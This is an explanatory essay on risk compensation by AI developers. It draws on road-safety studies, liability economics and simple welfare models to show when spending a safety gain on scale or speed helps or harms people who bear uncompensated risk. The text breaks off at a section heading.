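# Risk compensation by AI developers when they bear the full cost of remaining risk

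## What does it mean to offset a safety gain and to pay for the remaining risk?

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk once something has made them safer. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described this as people "using up" the extra safety. Economists also call it offsetting behavior, or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who claimed in 1975 to have found it on US roads.

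An AI company can respond in the same way. When its researchers make a model less likely to cause harm, the company can leave everything else as it was and keep the lower risk, or it can treat the improvement as a reason to release a more capable model, to more people, sooner. Whether anyone is worse off as a result depends on who pays for the harm that still happens, which a count of accidents doesn't show.

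### The terms

A safety gain is a reduction in the risk of a system at a given scale, capability and speed of use. Suppose a developer runs a chat assistant for one million people. Its expected harm (the sum of each harm's probability times its cost) is $2 per user per year, mostly from bad medical advice and code with security holes. The developer then trains the assistant to admit when it does not know an answer, which lowers expected harm to $1 per user per year, a safety gain of $1.

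Offsetting means responding to a safety gain by raising scale, capability or speed, which brings back some or all of the risk. Reassured by the safer assistant, the developer might open it to more people, let it make bank transfers as well as talk about them, or release its successor three months early. With one million users, total expected harm was $2 million a year before the gain and would be $1 million after it. If the developer expands access to 1.5 million users, the total is $1.5 million, so half of the gain is offset. At two million users the gain is fully offset, and beyond that total expected harm is higher than it was before the gain.

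Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after the developer takes precautions. Here it is $1.5 million a year if the developer stops at 1.5 million users. Some residual risk is normal, because any system that people use for something important has some.

A developer externalizes harm when it falls on other people and the developer does not pay for it. If the assistant writes faulty code for a hospital and patient records leak, the harm is externalized when the hospital absorbs the loss, and internalized when the developer compensates the hospital or pays an insurance premium that reflects the chance of such leaks. Taxes and the developer's own losses can also internalize harm. Most harms are only partly internalized, so φ (phi) denotes the fraction of expected harm that the developer pays for, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If the residual risk is H, the developer pays φH and other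 people bear (1 − φ)H.

Economists who study accidents also distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. The care level is the amount of precaution per unit of activity, such as the hours of testing behind each release or the share of conversations that the developer screens for trouble. The activity level for AI is the scale, capability or speed of development and deployment, so opening the assistant to another half a million people raises it. Driving is divided slightly differently, since the miles someone drives are activity but their speed through a village is a matter of care, which a court can judge.

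### Offsetting and crowding out

A safety gain can also disappear through what economists call crowding out, which is easy to confuse with offsetting. Crowding out happens when a developer does less safety work because others do it. Suppose academics publish a free tool that catches dangerous requests before a model answers them. A developer might adopt the tool and then lay off half of its own safety team, reasoning that the work is now done, which would be crowding out. It would be offsetting the gain if it instead kept its whole team and released a more capable model than it would otherwise have dared to.

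In the simplest models, total safety work is the sum of what outsiders do and what the developer does. Crowding out means the developer does less as outsiders do more. If the developer cuts its work by as much as outsiders add, the total doesn't rise and the system is no safer at any given scale. With offsetting, the developer doesn't cut its safety work, so the system is safer per use, but it is used more or in more powerful ways.

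Offsetting and crowding out can happen at the same time, and you could not tell from accident figures alone which had occurred. The difference still matters to anyone deciding whether to object, because offsetting at least gives users a better or earlier model, while crowding out saves the developer money and gives users nothing directly.

### Peltzman and the road-safety evidence

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required a set of safety features in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists several, including a belt for everyone in the car, dual brakes, a padded instrument panel, a windshield that is hard to penetrate and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices.

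Peltzman thought those studies ignored how drivers would respond to the rules. He estimated statistically what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. He argued that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a given crash.

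Economists disputed Peltzman's claim that drivers respond strongly enough to cancel the whole safety gain, but hardly any disputed that drivers respond. Critics said he had relied on aggregated death rates and poor proxy measures, and that a corrected version of his own model showed the rules saving lives. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it, but he maintained that the debate was about the size of the response in particular cases. His colleague Randall Kroszner writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts did save lives, though more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

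Researchers began re-estimating Peltzman's results within a few years. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that regulation prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. He also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions between regulated cars and pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

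Seat-belt laws later offered a cleaner test. A belt can save the person wearing it, but it can affect a pedestrian only by changing how the driver drives. If belts make drivers careless, deaths outside the car should rise as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav applied this test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They found that belt use cut deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car.

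Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier studies had found the opposite. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison links belt use with deaths. Once Cohen and Einav allowed for this, the apparent harm to people outside the car was no longer significant. They still estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. Their test gives little evidence that offsetting explains the gap.

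Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. The reduction was larger after four years than in the first, whereas one would expect it to shrink if drivers were gradually learning to take more risks in response to the added safety. Deaths outside the car did not rise in the main results. They did rise in some alternative analyses, notably when the economists weighted states by population and looked at states that had tightened an existing law, so the question is not fully settled.

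Studies of motor racing have found stronger offsetting. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The Fraser Institute chapter cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where compulsory head-and-neck restraints nearly eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race went up. Racing drivers know exactly what equipment they are wearing, and they have more to gain from speed than commuters do because they earn their living by going faster than their rivals.

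Some psychologists have proposed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which each person has a fixed target level of risk and adjusts their behavior until they return to it. Offsetting requires no such target and can be partial. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was "at best partial". Compensation also varies among cyclists. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* includes one study in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet and women did not.

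An international group of experts had reached a middle position decades earlier. They began reviewing how road users adapt to safety improvements in 1987, and their OECD report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), concluded that adaptation generally reduces safety gains without eliminating them. That still seems a fair reading of the road evidence, though some reviewers think it overstates the offsetting. A later critical survey of the theory and data judged the support for significant offsetting to be weak. It argued that theorists overrate how well drivers perceive changes in risk and lump together quite different rules and kinds of driving, and that the empirical studies are mixed and limited. The point about perception is a good one, because people can hardly compensate for protection they don't notice, such as a steering column that absorbs energy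 only in a crash.

Others think the weak findings may be due to flawed methods. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that crash tests leave out the driver's response, and that police accident reports cover only trips that ended in a crash. A device that prevents crashes, or leads people to take risks that cause them, changes who appears in such data. They cite a 2006 study they co-wrote, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Their objection applies more to work like Robertson's, which starts from fatal crashes, than to the state-by-state comparisons of seat-belt laws. They accept that such comparisons can identify cause and effect, though only for a limited range of questions.

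None of these percentages carries over directly to AI. A developer usually tests for its safety gains, which most drivers never do, and the share of a gain it would offset has to be estimated separately.

### Who is worse off

Peltzman was asking whether the rules had met their stated goal of fewer deaths and injuries. The economist David Henderson attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results. He recalls at Econlib pointing out there that if safer cars let people drive more intensely, that is itself a benefit because it saves time. Noland (2013), in *From theory to practice in road safety policy*, likewise warns that casualty figures can miss the value of extra travel. On this view, a driver who uses better brakes to shorten a journey has exchanged a safety gain for something worth having, so an unchanged death toll does not prove that the brakes were wasted.

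That defense works much better for the driver than for the pedestrian. In Peltzman's data, people in cars travelled faster and fewer of them died, while people on foot bore a larger share of the danger. The total risk barely changed, but some of it shifted from people who chose it to people who did not.

The table shows the same split in numbers for the imaginary chat assistant. Its last two columns show how much harm other people bear when the developer pays for a fifth of the harm (φ = 0.2) and when it pays for all of it (φ = 1).

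| Situation | Users | Residual risk per year | Borne by others, φ = 0.2 | Borne by others, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety gain | 1 million | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $0 |
| After it, no offsetting | 1 million | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
| Half offset | 1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Fully offset | 2 million | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | $0 |
| More than fully offset | 3 million | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | $0 |

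The last row is a failure of safety work if we count only accidents. That judgment may well be right if the developer pays a fifth of the cost, because other people then bear $0.8 million a year more than they did before the assistant improved. If the developer pays the full cost, its victims are fully compensated and two million more people have an assistant. According to economic theory, a developer that pays in full will also expand only while the benefit exceeds the added harm, so its offsetting is efficient.

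The outcome then depends on φ. Courts, insurers or tax authorities could perhaps make developers pay the full expected cost of some AI harms, while the cost of others would stay with other people. The answer may differ between a botched bank transfer, a slow loss of trust in what people read online, and existential harm, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

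For ordinary accidents, φ depends heavily on whether strict liability or negligence applies. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. If the developer tested its assistant properly and the hospital's records leaked anyway, the developer would bear the loss under strict liability, but the hospital would bear it under negligence.

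The two rules also treat offsetting differently. If a developer keeps up its testing while growing from one million users to three million, a court applying negligence finds the testing adequate and awards nothing, so the developer pays for none of the extra harm. Under strict liability, the developer owes more with every user who suffers a loss. Crowding out is easier for a negligence court to catch, since a developer that has cut its testing below a reasonable standard is liable for the harm that results. Even strict liability brings φ to 1 only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and bring a claim, and if the developer has the money to pay.

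## When is it efficient to spend a safety gain on scale or speed?

Economists call a choice efficient if no alternative would produce greater welfare, which is everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs. A dollar counts the same whoever gets it, so an efficient choice can still be unfair to someone. Spending a safety gain on scale or speed is efficient in this sense when the developer bears the full cost of the remaining risk. A developer that bears only part of that cost will sometimes expand when expanding is inefficient.

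Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer sells an AI agent that pays bills and books travel. It has q million customers, and the agent's yearly benefit, after running costs, is 12q − q² million dollars. The first million customers add $11 million and the second million add $9 million. Each further million adds less, because the people with the most use for the agent sign up first. The agent sometimes pays the wrong person or leaks an account number, which causes expected harm of r dollars per customer per year. Total expected harm is then rq, and the developer pays the share φ of it. If the developer collects the whole benefit, it chooses q to maximize

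12q − q² − φrq.

One more customer brings in 12 − 2q dollars and costs the developer φr dollars. The developer expands until the two are equal, which gives

q = (12 − φr)/2,

or no customers at all if that number is negative.

Suppose the developer pays for all the harm its agent does (φ = 1), and the expected harm is $8 per customer. With two million customers, the benefit is $20 million, the harm is $16 million, and welfare is $4 million. Its engineers then add a confirmation step before large payments, which halves the harm to $4 per customer, and the developer grows to four million customers. The benefit rises to $32 million and welfare to $16 million. Counting botched payments would not show this gain, because expected harm is still $16 million.

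If the developer had stayed at two million customers, welfare would have been only $12 million. The extra two million customers added $12 million of benefit and $8 million of harm, so offsetting raised welfare by $4 million, a third of the total improvement.

The same calculation applies to speed. Let q be the number of months by which the developer brings forward a release, and r the expected harm from each month gained. The first month is worth $11 million and the second $9 million. A developer that pays for all the harm brings the release forward only as long as the benefit of going slightly earlier covers the added harm.

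### Why a developer that pays for everything picks the right scale

The developer in the example could work out without a regulator that four million was the right number. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why this holds for risky activities in general. The argument is easiest to follow in the notation of a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005).

Someone engages in a risky activity z times and spends x on care each time. The chance of an accident each time is p(x), which falls as care rises, though each further dollar of care achieves less. An accident does harm h to a stranger who could have done nothing to prevent it. The activity is worth u(z) to the person who does it, and each repetition adds less than the one before. Every repetition costs society the care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, so society's objective is to maximize

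u(z) − z[x + p(x)h].

The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. It doesn't depend on the level of activity, z, because the sum is the same for every repetition. The best level of activity, z*, is the one at which one more repetition is worth exactly x* + p(x*)h.

Under strict liability, the injurer spends x on care each time it acts and, with probability p(x), also pays damages of h. Its net gain is therefore u(z) − z[x + p(x)h]. This is the same as society's objective, so the injurer chooses both x* and z* when it maximizes its own gain. The court only has to measure the harm and award damages equal to it, without knowing x* or z*.

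The AI agent is a case of this problem with the care decision already made, so r stands for p(x*)h and the running costs include x*. A safety gain lowers the cost to society of each repetition, which raises the efficient number of repetitions. A developer that kept its old scale would be doing too little, both for society and for itself. Shavell's formula assumes that doubling the activity doubles the expected harm, which may be wrong for AI if problems compound as systems spread. But he notes that the qualitative results don't depend on this assumption, since an injurer that pays for all harm still does so when harm grows faster than scale.

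The argument does depend on other assumptions. Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that all parties are risk-neutral, meaning they see no difference between a certain loss of $10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. He also assumes that damages equal the harm and that the injurer pays them. The argument also holds only if the developer judges its risks correctly, gains nothing merely from beating a rival, and collects the benefits it creates.

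### What goes wrong under negligence

Suppose instead that the injurer is liable only for negligence, and that the court sets the standard of care at x*. Falling short of x* would cost the injurer more in damages than it saved on care, so the injurer chooses x*, which is the right level of care. But each repetition of the activity now costs the injurer only x*, while it costs society x* + p(x*)h, so the injurer repeats it too often. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim. The trip is worth very little to the driver, who has no reason to weigh the risk it still poses to pedestrians.

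In the agent example, a developer that meets the court's standard behaves as if φ were 0. It serves six million customers whether r is 8 or 4, because beyond that point one more customer is worth nothing. Welfare is −$12 million before the confirmation step and $12 million after it, compared with $4 million and $16 million when the developer paid for all the harm. The safety gain is worth more to society under negligence ($24 million rather than $12 million) because it protects more customers, but welfare is lower under negligence at both levels of danger.

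Courts could in principle set a standard for scale as well as care. Shavell doubts that they are competent to do so, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Even limiting every firm's output would not be enough, a point he credits to A. Mitchell Polinsky, because too many firms would enter the industry. A court can determine whether an AI developer skipped a test, but it could hardly judge whether a fully tested model should have come out in June instead of March.

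Courts have a cruder remedy: they can demand more care than each use justifies on its own. Shavell shows that under fairly weak assumptions the best negligence standard is above x*. The extra care prevents some accidents, and its cost slightly reduces the scale of the activity by making it less attractive. If courts judged AI developers by negligence, this would be a reason to require somewhat more testing per release than the release itself warrants.

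A negligence standard leaves out more than scale. An injurer will neglect any precaution that a court can't observe or evaluate, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, whereas an injurer who pays for all harm has reason to take those precautions too. Shavell gives the example of a firm's research into safety technology. Under negligence, a developer can meet the current standard of care and still invest too little in research that would make later systems safer. Negligence would then lead to fewer safety gains, as well as leaving scale unchecked.

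The law already applies strict liability to some activities, such as using explosives and keeping wild animals. Shavell suggests that these activities share two features. They are distinctive and dangerous enough to be worth restraining, and the people they put at risk are just going about their ordinary lives, so nobody would want them to do less of that. If an AI agent leaks the records of someone who has never used it, that person fits the second description well.

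### Prices, customers and victims who can protect themselves

The developer in the example kept the whole benefit of its agent, but the argument also holds if competition passes that benefit to customers. Suppose many developers sell the same agent. Competition pushes the price down to cost, which is φr, the amount each developer expects to pay per customer for harm, if we ignore running costs. People sign up as long as the agent is worth more to them than the price. With φ = 1, a fall in r from 8 to 4 cuts the price from $8 to $4, and the number of customers doubles from two to four million as before. The offsetting happens through the price, without any developer having to decide to take more risk, and it is efficient because the price includes the harm.

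Under negligence, the price leaves out the harm, so customers buy too much. In Shavell's example, careful taxi firms owe injured pedestrians nothing, so their fares are too low and they carry too many passengers. For harm to strangers, he ranks the liability rules the same way with or without a market. Strict liability is efficient, negligence is worse, and no liability is generally worse still.

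When the victims are the customers themselves, the answer turns on what they know. Shavell considers three cases:

- If customers know how risky each seller is, every rule is efficient, including no liability. They count their own expected losses as part of the price and avoid sellers whose total is too high.
- If they know only the average risk in the industry, they buy the right amount, but a seller that takes more care gets no credit for it. Some form of liability is then necessary to make sellers careful.
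- If they misjudge even the average, only strict liability works, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to judge the risk at all.

Shavell adds that the last result holds only for harm that money can fully compensate. If customers underestimate the chance that an activity will kill them, they will take on more risk than they would if they knew the danger, no matter how much the seller owes afterwards.

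Full compensation can lead victims to use a risky product too much. Shavell compares a restaurant meal, which a customer can only buy or not buy, with a lawn mower, which its owner can use every week or twice a summer. For a product like the mower, strict liability makes the seller careful and the price right, but owners mow too often. If they understand the risk, they do better under negligence, where they bear the cost of accidents that the maker could not reasonably have prevented. An AI agent looks more like the mower, since a company might use the bill-paying agent for a few routine invoices or for every payment it makes. If the developer compensates the company in full for every mistake, the company has no reason to limit its use.

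Shavell proves that when victims are strangers to the injurer and their own activity also affects the risk, no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can be fully efficient. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right scale of activity, and a payment from one to the other can't make both bear it.

The solution is to separate what the injurer pays from what the victim receives. Shavell notes in his survey that if developers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both would face the full cost. The developer's share φ would be 1 even though victims received nothing. This is efficient, but people who think victims deserve compensation will dislike it.

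### Counting only the effect on others

Shavell compares liability rules and takes the technology as given. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, start from a new safety technology and ask what offsetting does to its value. They consider many people who can endanger one another, such as drivers, or people who might pass on an infection. How well each person does depends on their own precautions, on the average precautions of everyone else and on the state of the technology. When the technology improves a little, welfare changes by

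direct effect + (externality × change in behavior).

The direct effect is what people would gain if nobody changed their behavior. The externality is how much one person gains or loses when everyone else becomes slightly more careful.

A person's own change in behavior adds nothing else to the formula because people have already chosen the level of care at which the burden of a little more would equal its benefit to them. A small step away from that point leaves them neither better nor worse off, a result economists call the envelope theorem. Only the effect on others remains, so if there is no externality, offsetting does no damage however strong it is.

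Hoy and Polborn give an example in which a better treatment reduces the loss from a disease from 10 healthy years of life to 9. In their first case the disease isn't contagious, and nobody's precautions affect anyone else. People become less careful once the treatment is available, which raises their chance of falling ill from 20 to 30 percent and their expected loss from 2 years to 2.7. But the burden of taking precautions, measured in the same units, falls from 5 to 4.05, so the total of the two drops from 7 to 6.75. That gain of 0.25 is larger than the 0.2 a planner would predict by assuming that nobody changes their behavior.

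In their second case the starting risk is lower, and only 30 percent of the effect of precautions comes from a person's own and the other 70 percent from everyone else's. People relax by the same tenth as before. The chance of a loss rises from 10 to 13 percent and the total cost from 1.45 to 1.535, so the better treatment leaves everyone worse off. Relaxing was in each person's own interest, but none of them counted the danger to others. Hoy and Polborn conclude that the size of the offsetting is a poor guide to whether a safety technology has helped.

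Safety technology can also lead people to take more care. In their model, a technology that makes accidents less severe always leads people to take less care, but one that makes accidents less likely can lead them to take more or less. Good brakes may encourage alertness because they help alert drivers more, whereas rumble strips that wake a drowsy driver make it less important to stop for a rest. An AI developer might face both effects. A monitoring tool that flags suspicious actions is more useful when there are more staff to read the flags, so it could lead the developer to hire more reviewers. A cap on the size of each payment the AI can make reduces the loss from each mistake, which makes reviewing less worthwhile.

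The formula also applies to the bill-paying agent, except that the harm runs only from the developer to other people. When r falls by a dollar, the direct effect is q, because serving each existing customer causes a dollar less harm. The externality is the part of the harm that the developer does not pay for, which is (1 − φ)r for each added customer. It is zero when φ = 1, as in the first example.

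Now suppose the developer pays for half of the harm (φ = 0.5) and sells a more dangerous agent, which controls its customers' whole bank accounts and does $20 of expected harm per customer. With one million customers, the benefit is $11 million and the harm is $20 million, so welfare is −$9 million. A safety gain then lowers the harm to $16 per customer, and the developer doubles its customers to two million. Expected harm rises to $32 million while the benefit rises only to $20 million, so welfare falls to −$12 million. The developer's profit after paying its half of the harm rises from $1 million to $4 million, but everyone else is $6 million worse off.

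*On the Consequences of Behavioral Adaptations in the Cost-Benefit Analysis of Road Safety Measures* (Gossner and Picard, 2005) derives a similar correction for road projects. As Hoy and Polborn describe the model, losses are financial, and drivers affect each other through the insurance market instead of by colliding. If a safer road leads people to drive faster, insurers pay for part of the extra damage and recover it from everyone's premiums. The correction is to value the road as if driving would stay the same, then subtract only the extra insured losses caused by the change in driving. The uninsured losses aren't subtracted because a driver who chose to go faster has already weighed them against the time saved.

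The same rule gives a quick estimate for the agent, if we treat the half of the harm that the developer doesn't pay as the insured half. At an unchanged one million customers, the safety gain is worth $4 million. The added million customers bring $16 million of harm, of which other people bear $8 million, so the estimate is −$4 million. This is close to the true −$3 million, though not equal to it, because the rule is exact only for small changes and this one was large. Ignoring the developer's response would have given a gain of $4 million, and counting only total harm would have given a loss of $12 million. Insurance can produce the same result for a developer that is liable for all the harm, because if its premium doesn't rise with the number of its customers, its effective φ for each new customer is below 1.

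### When a safety gain makes things worse

At the scale the developer chooses, serving the last customer creates value of φr and harm of r, a net cost to society of (1 − φ)r. In the example where the developer pays for half the harm, the last customer after the safety gain brings $8 of value and $16 of harm, a net cost of $8. Earlier customers in the expansion get more value from the agent, so the added million customers cost society $7 million in total rather than $8 million. That loss exceeds the $4 million gained from making service to the first million customers safer.

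In general, when r falls by a small amount, welfare rises by

q − (φ/2)(1 − φ)r

for each dollar of the fall. The first term is the direct effect. In the second, φ/2 is the number of customers (in millions) that the developer adds for each dollar, and (1 − φ)r is what each of them costs society. The safety gain backfires if the second term is larger than the first, and substituting for q shows that this happens when

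r > 12/[φ(2 − φ)].

There is also an upper limit, because the developer sells nothing once r reaches 12/φ. For any φ between 0 and 1, the factor 2 − φ is greater than 1, so the first threshold is lower than the second. Every developer that pays some but not all of the cost therefore has a range of danger in which making its product slightly safer lowers welfare. As φ falls, this range widens and shifts toward greater danger. It runs from about $12.1 to $13.3 per customer at φ = 0.9, from $16 to $24 at φ = 0.5, and from about $63 to $120 at φ = 0.1.

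Welfare recovers if safety keeps improving. When the developer pays half the cost of the remaining risk, welfare is lowest when that cost is $16 per customer. Welfare is back to zero at $8 and reaches $15 million at $4, slightly less than the $16 million it would reach if the developer paid the full cost. Making a dangerous product safer can therefore reduce welfare, even when a larger safety gain would increase it.

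This table compares the half-paying developer with the other two. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars a year, except harm per customer, which is in dollars.

| Paid share φ | Harm per customer r | Customers (millions) | Benefit | Expected harm | Harm borne by others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 10 | −9 |
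| 0.5 | 16 | 2 | 20 | 32 | 16 | −12 |
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 36 | 120 | 120 | −84 |
| 0 | 16 | 6 | 36 | 96 | 96 | −60 |

The developer that pays nothing for harm doesn't offset at all. Harm never limited its expansion, so a safety gain gives it no reason to expand further, and the public gets the whole gain. Ranking developers by how little they offset would put this one first, although it does by far the most harm. The developer that pays for all the harm offsets its entire gain and would rank much lower, but it would not sell the dangerous agent in the lower rows, because even the keenest customer gets only about $12 of benefit from it and the harm is $16 or $20.

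In this example a safety gain can backfire only on a product that nobody should be selling, because the lower threshold is always above $12. This result comes from assuming that the benefit of each new customer declines in a straight line. For other patterns of demand, a safety gain backfires when (1 − φ)ε is greater than 1, where ε is the percentage by which scale grows when harm per unit falls by 1 percent. A developer that pays for half the harm would have to expand by more than 2 percent for every 1 percent cut in harm per unit. The gain could then lower welfare even for a product that society would want at a smaller scale. Demand this sensitive may be unusual, but ε could be measured.

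The share a developer pays also determines how much it would spend on finding safety gains. The developer that pays for everything earns $12 million more when r falls from 8 to 4. Society gains the same amount, so the developer will fund the research whenever it is worth its cost. The developer that pays nothing would spend nothing to lower r from 20 to 16, although the public would gain $24 million. The half-paying developer would spend up to $3 million to lower r from 20 to 16, but this would leave society $3 million worse off before counting the cost of the research.

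### A model of AI deployment and cyber risk

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to companies that use AI in their own operations. A company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes it more productive, but also gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful breach more damaging. The size of the loss from a breach, λ, depends on things like how well the company has isolated its data. A company with better isolation has a lower λ and deploys more AI, which is offsetting in the sense used here.

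A breach can also hurt the company's customers, its partners and critical infrastructure. Choi assumes that outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the company loses. A planner who counts everyone's losses then solves the company's problem with a loss of (1 + e)λ instead of λ. The paid share φ is 1/(1 + e), so a company whose breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the company (e = 1) has a φ of 0.5.

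A company can deploy much more than a planner would choose. With Choi's values for financial services (λ = 1.25 and e = 1), the company's deployment index is 1.84, while Choi's formula gives about 0.53 for a planner who controls both deployment and security spending. A regulator who can limit deployment but cannot make the company spend more on security would set the index lower still, at 0.26, because the company's defenses reflect only its own losses. In healthcare, which has the highest losses of the four industries compared (λ = 2 and e = 1.5), the regulator would allow no deployment, while the company chooses 1.

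In Choi's formulas, a safety gain can also leave the company and outsiders worse off in total. Suppose a healthcare company improves its data walls enough to bring λ down from 2 to 1.25, the level for financial services, and raises its deployment from 1 to 1.84. Its own expected breach losses rise from 2 to about 2.9, but its profit also rises, from 0.5 to about 1.7, so the improvement would be a clear gain if no outsiders were harmed. If outsiders lose 1.5 times as much as the company, their losses rise from 3 to about 4.4, and the total for everyone falls slightly, from −2.5 to −2.7.

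Most of these results come from the assumption that outsiders' losses are a fixed multiple of the company's, which makes the planner's problem the same as the company's but with a bigger loss. No single multiplier would fit if a breach cost the company almost nothing but exposed millions of patients, or if outsiders' losses grew faster than the company's as deployment spread. The assumption seems reasonable for a stolen customer database, where the company's costs are roughly proportional to the number of records, and less so for an agent that attacks somebody else's network.

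Choi's paper focuses more on another assumption, that companies give more capable AI wider access to their systems because their controls have not caught up. This assumption leads to what Choi calls the deployment paradox, in which better AI can make a company deploy less where breach losses are high. If companies could give capable systems narrow access, the paradox would disappear, but the gap between company and planner would remain because the planner would still count outsiders' losses and the company would still ignore them.

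The model covers one company at one moment, facing attackers who do not adapt. Choi notes that competition could push companies into deploying systems they would otherwise reject. The values of λ come from IBM's figures on the average cost of a breach in each industry, scaled so that the global average is 1. Choi presents the calculations as illustrations of the model, not as estimates of how much AI anyone uses. The values of e are assumptions, and φ for a real company would depend entirely on them.

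## How much of a safety gain would an AI developer offset?

The developer of the bill-paying agent was cautious only because harm cost it money. A developer has another reason for caution when a catastrophe could kill everyone, because its staff and owners would die too. We can use theory to get an idea of how much a safety gain would reduce that caution. There is also some evidence from 2026, when two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed down, citing safety.

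### One developer and one catastrophe

A simple model from 2024 covers a single developer whose system either causes an existential catastrophe or does no harm. People outside the developer first do an amount S of safety work. The developer then picks C, one number for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. Everyone survives with probability

e^(−C/S).

The developer's utility (how much it values the outcome) is C + k if everyone survives and 0 otherwise. The constant k is the value the developer puts on life without the system, compared with catastrophe. The developer does no safety work itself, so crowding out can't happen and any change in its behavior is offsetting.

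The developer maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A little more capability raises the second factor by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by the proportion 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two proportions are equal, which gives

C = S − k,

or no system at all if S is less than k. Survival is then e^(k/S − 1).

When k = 0, survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. If outsiders double S, each unit of C reduces survival half as much as before, and the developer responds by doubling C, which offsets the entire safety gain.

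When k is above 0, the developer offsets more than the entire safety gain. Suppose k = 1 and outsiders raise S from 2 to 4. The developer wants to double C + 1 from 2 to 4, so it triples C from 1 to 3. Survival falls from 61 to 47 percent, whereas it would have risen to 78 percent if the developer had kept C at 1.

A developer that values ordinary life offsets more of a safety gain than one that doesn't, because it starts out more cautious. While S is below k, it builds nothing and everyone survives, so the first effect of further safety work is to make building worthwhile. Similarly, if aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the first ones, almost nobody would fly and plane crashes would kill fewer people than they do.

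A developer with a negative k thinks life without its system is worse than catastrophe. It takes large risks from the start, and safety work does raise survival. With k = −1, increasing S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 to 29 percent.

These results depend partly on the formula for survival. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, a developer with k = 0 always chooses a survival chance of two thirds, so offsetting is again complete. With k = 1, survival falls from 85 to 81 percent when S goes from 2 to 4, a milder backfire than under the earlier formula. In both versions, safety work lets the developer have more capability at the same chance of survival.

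Some safety work has the opposite effect. Suppose a filter reliably stops today's chat assistant from helping someone build a weapon, but a much more capable system could get around it. Because the filter makes only today's assistant safer, it gives the developer a reason to stay with that assistant.

Offsetting also takes time, and survival in the main example stays at 78 percent until the developer has built its more capable system. Slow offsetting therefore gives the public a period of lower risk, but it is harder to detect.

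### Who gains from the extra capability

The developer is better off after the safety work, even though it is more likely to die. Its expected utility rises from 1.21 (61 percent of 2) to 1.89 (47 percent of 4).

A person with k = 10 agrees with the developer about the risk and gets the same benefit from the system, but values life without it much more. Her expected utility falls from 6.67 to 6.14, whereas it would have risen to 8.57 if the developer had left C at 1. In all of these cases she would prefer no system, which is worth 10 to her.

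In this example, people with a k below about 6 gain from the safety work and the developer's response combined, and people with a higher k lose. If everyone had the developer's k of 1, everyone would consider the fall in survival worthwhile, because offsetting does damage only when someone bears a harm that the developer ignores.

One critic of the model doubts that developers and safety researchers differ much in what they value. Many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from AI, and even people who care most about the distant future should accept some risk from a technology that might prevent other catastrophes. On this view, the two groups disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. But the public is much larger than either group, and many people may like their present lives well enough to have a high k.

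### A ceiling on useful capability

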